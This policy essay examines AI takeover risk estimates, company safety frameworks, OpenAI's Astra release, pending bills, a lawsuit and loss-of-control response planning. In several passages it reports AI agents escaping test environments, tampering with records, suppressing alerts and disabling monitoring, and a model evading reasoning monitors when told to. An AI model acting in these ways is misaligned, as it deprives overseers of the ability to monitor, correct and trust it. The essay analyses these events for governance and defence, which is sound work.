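Some of these people are estimating the chance of extinction, and others the chance of takeover or of a future that goes catastrophically wrong. Some estimates are conditional on what governments do, while others take likely government action into account. The estimates also cover different periods. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 percent a year. If Christiano's "high risk" means 20 percent over three years, it is about 7 percent a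 year. An average of the two would not represent either view.

Even one person's figures can vary widely. MIRI also quotes Hinton as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about events of this kind, because none has happened. People who estimate the risk of machine dominance therefore can't check their figures as a weather forecaster can, by counting how often it rained on days given a 10 percent chance of rain.

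The numbers are still useful. They show roughly how seriously a person takes the danger, since 0.01 percent is a very different opinion from 10 percent even if neither is precise. They also help people find out where they disagree. Two people who both say 5 percent may have opposite reasons, one thinking alignment is easy and the other thinking it is hard but that armies would stop a rogue machine. Asking both to estimate the probability of each premise would reveal this. The numbers are too rough to support fine distinctions, such as a claim that a new law lowered the risk from 8 percent to 7.

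A few years without a takeover won't settle how high the risk is, either. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a takeover in the next three years at 30 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If three years pass without a takeover, the chance that the first expert was right falls only from 50 percent to about 41 percent.

Intermediate events would be much more informative. If released AI systems sought power and did $1 trillion of damage, Carlsmith's first four premises would presumably all be true. On his original figures, the chance of machines permanently disempowering humanity by 2070 would rise from about 5 percent to 40 percent.

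## What safety planning is justified now

Someone who puts the chance of machine dominance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent can still agree on a lot of planning, because many precautions against a takeover also protect people from smaller, more likely harms.

### Where the positions agree

Pinker's evidence that societies learn from accidents supports incident reporting, since outsiders can't learn from an accident that a company keeps secret. LeCun's comparison with aircraft supports outside audits, because manufacturers don't decide alone whether a new aircraft is fit to fly. MIRI wants an off switch for the whole industry, and Kapoor and Narayanan want better ways to control individual agents. The table shows what each position implies, which is sometimes more than its defenders have publicly endorsed.

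| Measure | Careful development is enough | AI is a normal technology | People may lose control gradually | Machines may seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, including lost skills | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, of institutions too | Yes, but it may miss hidden aims |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Helps little | Yes |
| Power to stop a system | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people can take over the work | Yes, at every developer |
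| Pausing development | No | Only on strong evidence | Possibly, to give institutions time | Yes, if rivals pause too |
| Banning superintelligence | No | No, too hard to enforce | Undecided | Yes, until it is safe |
| Licensing | For risky uses | For risky uses | For uses that are hard to reverse | For powerful models |

The agreement in the first four rows is more limited than it looks. LeCun also wants developers to publish their models, after which no one could stop them from being used, and a good audit would not reassure MIRI.

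People who disagree about whether to pause AI development could also agree to prepare for a pause. Narayanan told Cotra that he could accept some kind of pause if the evidence for it was compelling. If that evidence arrived, governments would need inspectors who could check that companies had stopped, and a law that let someone order the pause. Both take time to create, and creating them doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

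### When it pays to prepare early

The advantage of waiting is that if the danger never comes, nobody has paid for the precaution. The disadvantage is that the danger may arrive first. Suppose a precaution costs K and takes L months to prepare, people get W months of warning, and the harm is m for each month they go unprotected. If W is at least as long as L, they can wait for the warning. Otherwise, with p as the chance that the danger comes at all, preparing now is better when

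p × m × (L − W) > (1 − p) × K

The right-hand side is multiplied by 1 − p because the money is wasted only if the danger never comes. If it does come, people have to pay for the precaution anyway.

For example, a government might need $50 million and 18 months to set up a team that can investigate AI incidents. If it expects six months of warning and $100 million of harm for each month without the team, it should start now as long as the chance of the danger is above 4 percent. With 15 months of warning, that threshold rises to about 14 percent.

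This calculation assumes that the precaution works and that the harm stops once the precaution is ready. A permanent loss of control would not stop, so the precaution would help only if it were ready in time.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, shows how long preparation can take. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. METR found that time horizons, its measure of how long a task AI can complete, double every 3.6 months. If that trend held, they would double five times before the measures started, a 32-fold rise. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, or more than 21 working weeks.

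The trend may not hold. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every 196 days, task length would rise about sevenfold. An agent that can do tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. But if lawmakers wrote detailed rules for agents that do three or four days' work, the agents would be very different by the time the rules applied. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by hiring and training inspectors first, and by letting the regulator adjust the technical limits later. If a measure started in six months, task length would rise only about threefold before then.

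### How company frameworks work

Several AI companies already describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them, and decide in advance which safeguards each ability requires. These plans do not require the companies to predict when a danger will arrive.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

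The strength of this commitment depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, says the framework sets no level of assurance that the safeguards must reach, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also change the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but that the new version let it consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Critics of careful development expect competition to create this kind of pressure.

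### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every agent running on it.

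Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading AI company to slow down because of what its own model could do. The company acted before it was sure, as thresholds are meant to make companies do. But its agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, so it had other reasons to be careful.

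The delay was short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

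OpenAI had some good evidence for that judgement. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten requests had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI also has other filters, which might still stop an attacker who got past the refusals.

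Monitoring a model's written reasoning had become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI had no sign that Astra does this without instructions, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules. Still, the company released its first Critical model with reasoning that was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

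The framework made OpenAI slow down and tighten its security, which is a reason to have one. It gives much less assurance that 27 days was long enough, because the same company wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and stood to profit from the release.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that different senior staff handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

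Dividing the work by subject puts experts in charge of each part, but the July attack involved hacking skill, a habit of cheating that training had reinforced, and cooperation between agents. A cyber specialist might have seen only the first. It matters less whether OpenAI still has a team with the old name than whether someone has the time and authority to look at all three together.

### What early rules can get wrong

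OpenAI's framework also shows how early rules can fit the wrong technology. The framework, first published in 2023, concentrated on the risks of releasing a model and required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Astra, the first model to reach that level, took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the models that did were below the threshold for those safeguards. OpenAI now wants an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". If Congress had passed a law with the same design in 2023, the law would have had the same gap and been harder to amend.

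Rules can also burden useful work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including security work that fixes flaws before attackers find them. A rule that made every hospital wait an extra month for software repairs could cause more break-ins than it prevented.

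Fixed costs tend to favour large companies. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that makes $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but they need to base the exemption on what a model can do as well as on company size, because a small team might build or modify something very dangerous.

These objections count strongly against detailed technical rules, but much less against reporting incidents or being able to stop a system. A duty to report a break-in would have applied to the July attack even if nobody writing the law had imagined agents leaving each other messages in a software store.

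### Calls to slow the frontier

Some AI company leaders now say development may have to slow down. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave two reasons in September: AI is automating more research, and monitoring is becoming less reliable.

Pacing the frontier means developing the most capable AI no faster than safety work can keep up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and his competitor OpenAI have both called for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, proposed combining joint action by the leading companies with government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. LeCun rejects such calls. Others want to go further. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international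 agreement to slow AI down.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30 for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The two aims are compatible if AI also makes people more capable. But enforcing such a limit would require measuring the capabilities of both AI and people, a difficulty Sienicki and Sienicki admit in their formula for the gap between AI and human control.

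OpenAI's pause in August showed that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But a short pause achieves little, since time horizons grow by about 9 percent in two weeks at the current rate METR reports. A company that stopped for a year would risk losing its customers, so a longer pause probably needs an agreement that outsiders can verify.

### Promises, bills and a lawsuit

In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord's voluntary standards include independent audits and protection against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

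The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

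Auditors' access, length of stay and freedom to publish without the company's permission matter more than when they are hired. A company could meet the auditor deadline by hiring someone and showing them very little. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack would probably have missed that the agents had tampered with records if OpenAI had not extended their visit.

Congress could require such access. Transformer describes three major proposals, none of which was law as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

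- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

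Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of preventing it if they could see the alerts and had the authority to act on them. The SAFE AI Act therefore comes closest to addressing what went wrong in July, but most of it would also take effect late.

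California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing state law on November 16, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

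The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Penalties for 80 violations would total only $400,000, so the order to change would matter much more.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators with a subpoena more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of an incident. If a law defined the term and required companies to report every incident, disclosure would not depend on a lawsuit.

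### Planning for loss of control

An emergency plan covers what people do once an AI is outside their control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* builds on two RAND frameworks from 2025. One, by Somani and colleagues, emphasizes how organizations should prepare and coordinate, and the other, by Boudreaux and colleagues, deals with the institutions a response would need. Responders have to detect the problem, verify that it is real, contain the AI, remove the threat and repair the damage, in that order.

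Detecting a problem and judging whether it is real can take far longer than stopping a model. OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The company also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so the whole process should take about an hour. That would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents needed almost 13 hours to gain wide administrator access.

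A 35-second switch would have made no difference in June, because the staff looked into an alert about the agents' message board and let the run continue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had sections on loss of control and on responding to serious incidents, so a written plan was not enough either. Monitoring can also fail. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Companies can find such weaknesses by running unannounced drills in which an agent misbehaves on purpose.

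Authority to act is harder to arrange when the response affects the public. Suppose that cutting off a region's network would cost $1 billion and could prevent a loss of $200 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 0.5 percent. But an official who acted whenever that chance was 1 percent would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Most officials would hesitate, because few would keep their jobs with that record. The law therefore needs to settle beforehand what evidence is enough and who may act on it. Making shutdowns less harmful would also help by reducing the damage from false alarms.

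Containment works by cutting off what an AI needs, which may be data centres, networks, electricity, factories or robots. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents from deliberate attempts by an AI to undermine human control. In an accident, for instance when many automated systems compete for electricity faster than people can intervene, breaking the connection between them may be enough. Automatic circuit breakers suit this case, and companies and governments can install them now at fairly low political cost. A hostile AI may adapt to each measure, so people need a planned series of stronger ones:

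1. Isolate and monitor particular systems.
2. Shut down networks or deny the AI computing power, with help from other countries.
3. Shut down critical infrastructure such as power, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

People can't safely lift these measures until they have removed the threat, because a hostile AI might have left dormant copies on other devices. OpenAI made a milder version of this mistake in July, when it rebuilt its software store but left the agents with the same reasons to communicate.

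In the worst scenarios, people could not regain control, so a plan for responding would be useless. Drawing on RAND research by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, the paper recommends security engineering to make those scenarios less likely. The protections would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around. For example, a robot could need a cryptographic key that only a person can supply, and a power station could have a physical switch that no software can override. Installing such protections across a country would be slow, which is a strong reason to begin before anyone knows whether they will be necessary.

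The paper is less convincing about gradual loss of control, which it groups with accidents. A circuit breaker works on a runaway market because traders can wait for trading to resume. People who depend on disability payments can't wait that way, so if a ministry has automated its claims, its recovery plan has to include keeping enough officers in practice while the AI is still working well.
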